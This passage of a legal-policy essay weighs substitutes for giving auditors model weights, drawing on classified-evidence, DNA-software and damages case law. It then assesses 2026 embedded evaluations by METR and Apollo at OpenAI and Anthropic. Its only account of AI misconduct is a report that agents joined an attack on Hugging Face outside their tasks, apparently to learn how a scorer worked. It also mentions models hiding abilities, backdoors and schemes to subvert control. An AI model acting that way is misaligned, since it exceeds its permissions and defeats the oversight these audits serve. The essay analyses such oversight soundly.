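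The interface also has to limit what it returns to the auditor. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal calculations could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so they suggest letting the developer object to a request and having someone else decide whether to grant it. If the developer alone decided, the arrangement would have the defect Justice Kennedy found in *Boumediene*, where a detainee with new evidence depended on an official's unreviewable decision.

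A remote test can't by itself prove that its results are genuine. Goyal and colleagues' swapped answers show that an auditor can tell little from outputs alone. They argue that activations from many layers are harder to fake than a single answer, but an auditor would still need a good probe and many samples to catch a developer that tried to fake them.

**Privacy-preserving computation.** A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside one and tested it on private questions from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The evaluators did this without receiving the weights or showing Google the questions. This deals with one of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box tests, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they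 haven't seen.

The pilot still tested only inputs and outputs. It can show how the model responds to a secret set of questions, but not how it would respond to others or how it reaches its answers. An enclave could presumably run white-box tests too, but they would need tools that can handle much larger computations.

Another approach lets the developer do most of the testing and the auditor check a small part of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) sets out a protocol for claims about averages, such as "the model gives a safe answer 99% of the time". If the auditor wants to catch an error of size *g*, the developer has to evaluate a number of answers proportional to 1/*g*², and the auditor a number proportional to 1/*g*. Ignoring constant factors, if *g* is 0.01, the developer evaluates about 10,000 answers and the auditor about 100.

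This could save a lot of money when people have to grade each answer. But it verifies only the developer's claim, under an agreed rule for what counts as safe and an agreed way of generating the questions. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the questions never trigger, and an average can be accurate even if the few unsafe answers are catastrophic.

Developers don't yet use these methods much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can help provide that access. It also describes an "implementation gap" between possible tools and those in use. A developer can't fairly call a substitute adequate if no auditor can use it yet.

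### Choosing an access level for the question

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels of access. Each covers the model, information about it and the time to test it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to earlier checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards; written reasoning | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
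| AL2 | Also output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Also detailed test methods and the settings for tools | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 |

Even AL3 doesn't list a copy of the weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, but they thought developers could clearly provide AL2. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol itself looks closest to AL1, which shows how low current practice is on this scale. Charnock and colleagues also count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, which adds to the disagreement over how to classify it.

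Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, they expect a backdoor to be very hard to find through queries, even if the auditor has all the training data. This seems to conflict with Goyal and colleagues' finding that auditors can sometimes trade access for queries. But Charnock and colleagues also accept that deeper access or better information could partly make up for a short testing period. The two papers are compatible if only some questions allow such trades, and Goyal and colleagues' results fit that pattern.

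Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation. Higher risk justifies closer scrutiny, but it doesn't determine which kind of access will help. For example, an auditor measuring a fairness gap in a very dangerous model may need only queries, while one who suspects a backdoor in a modest model may need access to its internals.

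Different questions in a single audit can require different kinds of access. In the earlier weapons example, an auditor could check the volunteers' scores by repeating the exercise, which requires black-box access to a version with fewer safeguards and enough time to recruit people. If the auditor suspects that the model was hiding its ability, fine-tuning would be more useful than another group of volunteers. An auditor who suspects that staff left out an earlier trial with a worse result needs logs and interviews, and the weights would not help.

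Black-box access could therefore be an adequate substitute for the weights when repeating the exercise, but not when investigating a hidden ability or a missing trial. Premise 4 must include the question being investigated, because the access needed depends on it. A developer that withholds the weights may still provide an adequate substitute for many questions if it offers the queries, fine-tuning, activations or records each one requires.

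## Other legal tests for replacing evidence or a remedy

Habeas review gives prisoners access to a court, but an AI auditor who can't see the weights or test logs lacks evidence. Courts have more specific rules for trials in which one side withholds evidence, including tests for when a summary or supervised inspection is good enough. Other cases address what a legislature owes people when it abolishes their right to sue, which is closer to the problem of a federal law that overrides state audit rules.

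### Summaries in place of classified evidence

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly to stop defendants from escaping prosecution by threatening to reveal secrets at trial. Once a judge has decided that a defendant may use certain classified information, section 6(c) lets prosecutors offer to replace it with a summary or an admission of the facts it would tend to prove. Under the U.S. Code (2013), the judge must accept the replacement if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If no replacement meets that test and the government still won't disclose the original, the judge must impose a sanction, normally dismissal of the charges.

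The judge decides what the original is needed for before considering a replacement. In *U.S. v. Libby*, the prosecution of a former aide to Vice President Cheney, the judge ruled that certain classified documents were relevant and admissible before he opened hearings on the government's substitutes in November 2006.

In *United States v. Moussaoui* (2004), the Fourth Circuit used the same test for witness testimony, although it held that the act did not strictly apply. Prosecutors had charged Zacarias Moussaoui with conspiracies related to the September 11 attacks and wanted the death penalty. He said he was meant to take part in a later operation, and he sought testimony from captured al-Qaeda members who might confirm this. The trial judge ordered the government to let Moussaoui's lawyers question them by video. The government refused, saying this would disrupt its intelligence work, and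 offered written statements based on summaries of what the witnesses had already told officials. The trial judge rejected the statements, ruled out the death penalty and barred prosecutors from arguing that Moussaoui was involved in the attacks.

All three appeal judges agreed that the witnesses could help Moussaoui and that the government's statements were inadequate. For one witness, the government had left out information that favoured Moussaoui and included an incriminating inference that the witness's own statements did not support. But two judges thought better statements could be adequate. They quoted the congressional negotiators, who wrote in their report on the 1980 act that "precise, concrete equivalence is not intended". The two judges concluded that a substitute is acceptable if it doesn't materially disadvantage the defendant.

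They also changed who would write the substitute. Moussaoui's lawyers would choose passages from the summaries, keeping the original wording where possible. Prosecutors could add a passage only if it was needed to explain or clarify one the defense had chosen. The trial judge would settle disputes and tell the jury where the statements came from.

Judge Roger Gregory dissented from this remedy. Moussaoui's lawyers still couldn't ask the witnesses whether he had known about the attacks, and the jury couldn't watch them answer. Officials had also forwarded only information with intelligence value, so a statement that cleared Moussaoui might never have reached the summaries. The majority called this unlikely and said it had seen no evidence of it. Gregory answered that the secrecy made such evidence impossible to get, which seems right. The Fourth Circuit later recorded that Moussaoui pleaded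 guilty to six conspiracy charges, so there was no trial on guilt.

Much of this would be useful for AI audits. Section 6(c) provides a clear baseline, which Chief Justice Roberts complained was missing in *Boumediene*. The judge compares what the defendant could do with the original and what he can do with the substitute. For an audit, the judge would compare what the auditor could find out with and without the withheld material. Goyal and colleagues made a similar comparison in their lie-detection experiments. Given their results, a judge could reasonably find that 3,000 transcripts gave an auditor substantially the same ability as 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, at least for familiar kinds of lie.

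The Fourth Circuit also addressed a problem auditors often face, having to justify a request for something they have never seen. Because Moussaoui had no access to the witnesses, the court required only a "plausible showing" that their testimony would matter. An auditor who requests a developer's test logs can't describe their contents either, but can explain what they probably contain and why that matters to the audit.

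In the weapons example, suppose the developer offers a two-page summary of its trial instead of the logs. If the summary gives both scores and describes the volunteers, the model version and the grading, the auditor can judge almost as well as with the logs whether a rise from 40 to 52 counts as serious help. But an auditor who suspects that staff left out an earlier, worse trial is in Moussaoui's position. Choosing passages from the developer's summaries won't help that auditor if the summaries omit the earlier trial.

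The majority in *Moussaoui* trusted the underlying reports partly because the officials needed accurate information for their own work. Similarly, logs that engineers keep for their own use may be more reliable than a document the company writes for an auditor. This is a reason to base substitutes on working records, though those records may still be incomplete.

Copying section 6(c) into an audit law would not by itself entitle auditors to anything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* says the act is procedural and neither adds to nor reduces a defendant's substantive rights. Moussaoui's right to the witnesses came from the Sixth Amendment, and the test only determined what could replace their testimony.

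### The source code of a DNA program

In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a private company, Cybergenetics, held the secret information. Police arrested Pickett and another man after a fatal 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Some of the DNA from the guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more likely a DNA mixture is if a particular person contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. Its results linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask.

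Before a New Jersey court could admit evidence from this new kind of software, prosecutors had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted the software. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program, so that their expert could check whether the program did what the company said. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed and ordered access under a protective order, which limits who can see confidential material and how they can use it.

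The court held that a defendant must show a particularised need for the code. It listed four considerations: whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific the request is; how the court can protect the company's secrets; and anything else distinctive about the case. Pickett's expert had reviewed similar programs and explained in detail what he needed. The order also covered test records, bug reports and change logs. In an AI audit, access to these would count as outside-the-box access.

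Prosecutors had offered two substitutes for full access, and the court accepted neither.

One was a set of 36 validation studies, in which testers ran the program on DNA samples and checked the results. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. None of the 36 examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The court added that the program's output is unusually hard to check from outside. There is no independently known right answer for the probability ratio TrueAllele produces, whereas a laboratory can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood test.

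The other substitute was a restricted inspection, in which the company would let an expert read the code under supervision and take notes by hand. The company also wanted automatic liability of $1 million if anyone mishandled the material. Perlin had estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. The court used this estimate against the prosecution, reasoning that an expert who could only read the code, and not run it, could not review it properly. It also noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California, where the secrets can be extremely valuable, includes no such penalty.

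Terms like these could make AI access inadequate even when a developer shows an auditor everything. A small non-profit might be unable to accept $1 million in liability, and an auditor allowed to look at a model's activations but not to run new tests would learn little. Pickett's proposed protective order instead guarded against leaks by barring anyone with a commercial interest in competing software from seeing the code, and a court can punish violations of such an order as contempt.

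*Pickett* is weaker authority than its confident tone suggests. Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called those decisions a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on an early ruling that relied on Perlin's testimony and studies. That is a good reason to give less weight to the number of contrary decisions, but *Pickett* is still an outlier.

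The evidence that reviewing code finds errors that testing misses was also mixed. New York City's program, FST, strongly supports the court's view. It had passed validation studies before a court-ordered release of its code led to the discovery of an undisclosed step that discarded some of the data. The court's other main example was STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. The court first wrote that independent reviewers had uncovered STRmix's errors in the code, but later accepted the state's point that testing had found them first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a statement disputing what several of the briefs had told the court about its software. STRmix had an obvious interest in disputing the briefs, but the court's concession already weakens the example.

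The comparison with AI weights is also imperfect, because a skilled person can read source code and sometimes spot a mistake, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. A closer parallel is the court's requirement that the expert be able to run the program and see how its makers had tested and changed it. An auditor could do the same with a model on the developer's premises, without taking a copy of the weights.

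The access in *Pickett* also did little to inform the public. The expert could use the code only to challenge the evidence in that case, and the order Pickett proposed kept the material under seal. A defendant in another state would have to argue for access again. An AI audit is usually meant to help people who will never see the material, so such confidentiality would defeat much of its purpose unless the auditor could publish its conclusions.

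### Damages claims that legislatures abolish

Courts have also considered substitutes for the right to sue over an injury. The phrase "reasonably just substitute" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central Railroad Company v. White* (1917), a challenge to New York's workers' compensation law. Before the law, an injured worker or his family could sue and perhaps win a large award, but the employer had several strong defences. The law replaced the right to sue with fixed payments that required no proof of fault.

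The Supreme Court upheld the law because each side gained something in exchange for what it lost. The Court suggested that a state might not be able to abolish all the old rules on employers' liability without "setting up something adequate in their stead", but it did not have to decide the question because New York had provided a substitute. Stevens's remark about an "adequate substitute" in *St. Cyr* similarly raised a doubt about a law that provided no substitute, and the Court again decided the case on another basis.

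The question came up again in a challenge to the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) recounts that people living near two plants Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that the cap violated their constitutional rights to due process and equal protection, and that a trial court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978). The justices said it was not clear that the Constitution requires any substitute when Congress limits damages claims. They left that question open because they thought the act provided a reasonably just substitute.

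In return for the cap, the companies had to waive their legal defences after a serious accident, and the compensation had identified sources. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the operators of 63 plants would contribute $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the federal government the remaining $105 million. Without the act, victims could have sued for all their losses, but a bankrupt power company might have paid them very little. The Court therefore compared the fund with what victims could realistically have collected rather than with what the old law entitled them to.

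A similar comparison would sometimes favour developers. If an auditor lacks the computing power to make full use of a large model's weights, supervised access to the developer's machines could be more useful than a copy of the weights.

In other ways, *Duke Power* is too lenient to be a good model for audits. Congress had promised to consider further action if damages exceeded the cap, and the Court counted this promise in the act's favour although it guaranteed no particular payment. In *Boumediene*, by contrast, the Court counted an official's freedom to refuse a new hearing against the Guantánamo procedure. A substitute for damages can also differ greatly from the right it replaces, since both provide compensation. If Congress replaced AI audits with compulsory insurance, victims of an accident might be well compensated, but nobody would have learned beforehand whether the model was dangerous.

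Some state constitutions go further than the federal one. Florida's constitution promises that the courts "shall be open to every person for redress of any injury". In *Kluger v. White* (1973), the Supreme Court of Florida used this clause to strike down part of the state's car insurance law. The law had abolished most lawsuits over damage to cars and left owners to claim on their own insurance. Owners without that insurance could sue only for losses above $550. Clara Kluger had no such insurance, and her car, which another driver had wrecked, was worth only $250, so she could recover nothing.

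The court ruled for her 4–3, holding that the legislature may not abolish an established right to sue unless it provides a "reasonable alternative" or shows an "overpowering public necessity" that it cannot meet any other way. Workers' compensation passed this test because it gave employees a different remedy. The dissenters replied that Kluger had been offered insurance and turned it down, and that people have no right to keep the law as it is. They had a point about Kluger's own choices, but as the majority noted, the legislature could have avoided the problem by making the insurance compulsory.

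Under *Kluger*, whoever removes a protected right must replace it, which is the rule that premise 1 of the argument about AI access needs. The Florida court decided the case on that rule, whereas the US Supreme Court did not decide *St. Cyr*, *White* or *Duke Power* on it. The exception in *Kluger* would also fit the argument about theft of weights. A legislature that wanted to abolish a right of access on security grounds would have to show that secure rooms or remote testing couldn't solve the problem.

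But the rule protects only rights that existed in Florida before the state adopted its current constitutional guarantees, or that belonged to its inherited common law. No right to audit an AI model meets that condition. The rule also doesn't cover every reduction of a right. The court distinguished an earlier law that made it harder for passengers to sue drivers but didn't abolish their claims. On that reasoning, a legislature could cut an audit from three weeks to three days without providing anything in return.

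Kluger's position resembles the public's under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which would block state audit requirements even for developers too small to need a federal audit. Florida's constitution doesn't bind Congress, so *Kluger* offers no legal remedy for this gap and is only an example of a court refusing to accept a similar one.

### How the tests compare with the habeas rule

| Area of law | Who is bound | What is replaced | Who judges adequacy | How secrecy is handled |
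|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habeas corpus | The federal government | Court review of a detention | A court hearing the detainee's case | The court protects secrets during its review |
| Classified evidence | Federal prosecutors | Information the defendant may use | The trial judge | A summary or admission, with a closed hearing if the Attorney General asks |
| Proprietary software | State prosecutors who rely on the software | Full access to the code, if studies or a limited inspection would do | The trial judge | A protective order |
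| Federal cases on damages | Legislatures, if the Constitution requires a substitute at all | A right to sue for damages | A court reviewing the statute | Not at issue |
| Florida's right to a remedy | The state legislature | An established right to sue | A court reviewing the statute | Not at issue |

None of these rules gives an outsider a general right to examine a private company's product. The damages cases most resemble the usual relationships in AI, because in them a legislature changed what one private party could demand from another. They are therefore a better model than habeas corpus for federal preemption of state audit laws, but a poor guide to what an auditor needs to see, because the courts were evaluating payments rather than information.

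Section 6(c) and *Pickett* fit that problem much better. In both, one side has information that the other needs to test a claim, and there is a serious reason not to publish it. They also cover most of the five habeas criteria, including whether a reviewer can reach the disputed question and use the relevant evidence.

Both are limited as models for AI because they depend on a judge and a pending case. The judge can examine the secret material, compare it with the proposed substitute and reject a bad one. Withholding the material can also harm the prosecution. The government can keep its secrets, but a court may then dismiss the charges. A prosecutor who can't obtain a company's source code may have to do without the software's results. Before a model's release there is usually no such case, so a developer that refuses an auditor's request loses nothing unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

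An ordinary lawsuit can provide a judge where there otherwise isn't one. *Pickett* cites several civil cases in which courts ordered companies to disclose source code under protective orders, and someone suing an AI developer could ask for the same kind of order. But that person would normally need to have been injured first, which is too late for an audit meant to prevent the injury.

The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this, because a judge enforcing a verifier's access could decide whether the weights or a substitute, such as supervised testing, were "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. But the verifier could not bring that case itself, and the bill would not make the developer delay a release while the court decided.

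## Three outside assessments of 2026 measured against the adequacy test

In the second half of 2026, two evaluation groups gained much more access to AI developers than outsiders usually had. METR worked from OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and later received employee-like access at Anthropic. Apollo Research agreed to a four-month pilot at OpenAI. No statute required this access and no judge supervised it, so the developers and auditors settled the terms between themselves. Enough of those terms are public to compare them with the five criteria for an adequate substitute for habeas corpus.

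None of these arrangements replaced an earlier right of review, so a developer that falls short of a criterion hasn't broken any duty. The comparison measures only how much a review on those terms could settle.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the end of that month OpenAI had let outsiders in to study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

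The original plan was for two days. In its first report to OpenAI, the team raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back for two more days to clear these up and run further experiments. In its second report, the team noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team a third time, in mid-August, and supplied a more complete set. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

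The team had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, and why they joined an attack that they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI set the dates the assessment covered. The assessment excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication or check its claims.

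METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. Their actions seemed aimed more at learning how an automated scorer worked than at stealing the answers to their tasks. METR called its answers to the seven questions preliminary. Because each transcript was extremely long, METR used AI agents for much of the analysis, and it described them as often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the published one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI had agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

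### METR's access at Anthropic

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on October 15, it said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

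METR was already working at Anthropic on a study of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The study ran from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The study was mostly over before Anthropic announced the new access, so it is better evidence of how the two organisations deal with each other than of how the October terms work.

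METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other developers' models.

Readers can't check most of what persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

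METR could at least tell readers about the removals. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR had divided control similarly for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which four companies approved which non-public evidence could appear but, according to METR, had no editorial control. METR's policy is to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

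This is close to the clear-statement default that *St. Cyr* suggests for audits, and it improves on OpenAI's 2025 contracts, but it doesn't make a redacted finding easier to verify.

### Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

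Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what Apollo gets for the first stage. The list includes selected models and training checkpoints (some unreleased), relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, and computing power for independent tests. OpenAI researchers will also provide context.

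Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues repeated a safety test until the model passed. Apollo could look for the earlier runs in the records it can access and report any it found. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to formally attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't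 publish what the engineer had said.

Apollo also can't talk freely to everyone at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves contacts in advance. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees with complaints, the ones an auditor would most like to hear from, because they may not want the company to know who they are.

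### How the arrangements meet the criteria

| Criterion | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review reaches the contested question | Partly met: it covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response | Met: METR can examine the company's own claims about risk | Met: the four claims cover the behaviour in dispute |
| The reviewer can obtain and use the relevant evidence | Partly met: METR got raw transcripts, but OpenAI supplied the datasets | Partly met: the new access is broad, but the November study had gaps | Partly met: Apollo gets internal records but faces limits on interviews |
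| The reviewer is independent | Partly met: METR took no payment but needed OpenAI's goodwill | Partly met: the same | Partly met: Apollo has a continuing research relationship with OpenAI |
| The reviewer can correct an error | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| The review is available in time and not at the discretion of the party reviewed | Not met: it was fast, but only by invitation | Partly met: METR can work before release, but no law guarantees its access | Partly met: Apollo has four months, but OpenAI controls much of the access |

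METR's review of the Hugging Face attack gave a serious answer to why the agents attacked. It did not address whether OpenAI had handled the attack well or whether its remedies would prevent another. So it reached the contested question only if that question was why the agents attacked. The review that the government conceded in *St. Cyr* had a similar gap.

METR got closer to the disputed question at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it is a mixed question, like the one in *Guerrero-Lasprilla*. METR had the private version of the company's report and extensive other data, so it didn't have to rely on a public summary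 for the facts.

The evidence criterion was harder to score for the OpenAI investigation. OpenAI gave METR more data whenever the team found a gap, and METR said this greatly strengthened the report. The appeals court in *Boumediene* couldn't have used such late evidence. But METR couldn't require OpenAI to fill the gaps. Even the final datasets lacked some relevant activity, and they were so large that the team couldn't be sure it had found everything important in them.

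The criterion concerns what the reviewer can use rather than what the public can see, so redaction alone does not count against an arrangement. Apollo's attestation rule comes closer to failing because it affects which facts Apollo can put in its findings, as well as the evidence it can show for them.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo will have asked the right four questions without answering them. It's too early to tell, since Apollo's two reports aren't due until it has done the work.

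METR was unusually frank about its independence. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run models. It also wrote that a report on a serious incident might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, but it faced a pressure that a judge in a habeas case doesn't, because the judge doesn't need the jailer's permission to hold another hearing. A legal right to return would remove that pressure, which refusing payment can't do.

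Apollo has a somewhat different problem. It had already worked with OpenAI to test the company's training against scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. That experience probably makes Apollo better at the job, but it also means Apollo may have to assess methods it helped study, for a company it presumably wants to keep working with.

On timing, OpenAI acted quickly. METR's team arrived just over two weeks after the attack, while the company was still investigating. But OpenAI decided whether there would be a first visit, a second and a third. Kennedy objected to that kind of discretion in *Boumediene*, and acting quickly doesn't remove it. The other two arrangements do a little better because they give the auditor a continuing place inside the company, but neither gives the auditor any recourse if the developer later declines to renew the arrangement.

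### The dispute over the terms

Evaluators had published their own standard before most of these terms existed. On September 18, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several people who run or work for evaluation groups. Those groups would benefit from generous terms, but they know better than most which restrictions hinder an evaluation.

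The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. The developer should not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
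4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, whether by suing evaluators or by putting their funding at risk.
5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's October terms come fairly close to the fifth condition, but OpenAI's don't. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research group and one of OpenAI's assessors, described its six weeks of access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, the information that ordinary audit reports most often leave out.

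OpenAI and Anthropic also kept broader redaction rights than the Forum wanted. In the August and November reports, they could remove any non-public information, even if it involved no critical interest. Much of what Anthropic removed may have involved one, but a narrower rule would have made the company justify each removal and given METR grounds to object.

Apollo had argued for more access than it got. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), dated September 29, says that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which followed a day later, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators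 lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers, and the pilot follows that design.

Apollo accepted terms in November that fell short of what it had called necessary in September. It defends the pilot as a step towards embedded evaluation and considers the right to explain the limits of its work essential. That seems a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, but people may remember that an independent group examined OpenAI's models and forget what it couldn't examine.

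Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he wrote that the pilots did not meet Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He thought Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models, looked like contract work.

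Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, objected most to the limits on talking to people. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell an auditor what it has missed. This is a strong point even for an auditor with very good technical access, because an auditor won't ask for the logs of an experiment it doesn't know took place.

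OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing the important safety claims.

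There is also a decent case for some kind of attestation rule. An engineer may misremember a test or exaggerate in conversation, and a company shouldn't have to see a careless remark published as a finding. But OpenAI could check the remark and publish a correction beside it. Under the present rule, OpenAI can keep an accurate remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds proof elsewhere.

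Anthropic's weakest point is probably its arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company that will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic announced the arrangement on the same day as the Forum's letter and said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers. This partnership is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition against other significant business.

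Payment alone is less of a worry. Companies pay their financial auditors, and Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so it is much less likely than a small non-profit to depend on one developer to survive. But since 2002, US law has barred financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. By that standard, Accenture's interest in selling Claude is a bigger problem than any fee for evaluating it.

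### Publication and the power to correct

METR and Apollo can at most publish their findings, whereas a habeas court can order release. Anthropic could continue to disagree after METR suggested that its models might have crossed the early warning threshold. METR's scope at OpenAI didn't even include the company's plans for preventing another attack.

Habeas courts don't always order release, though. St. Cyr won only the chance to have officials consider his request. A comparable power might let an auditor who found that a developer had misread its safety policy or relied on a bad test require the developer to decide again before going ahead. This power would be much weaker than a power to ban the model, but no auditor in the three arrangements has it.

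One reply is that publication can be enough. If the error is a false public statement, an auditor corrects much of it by publishing the truth. Publication can also prompt others to act. NPR reports that METR's study of Anthropic led to calls for new regulation, and California's attorney general could use an auditor's report as evidence that a developer had broken its own safety policy.

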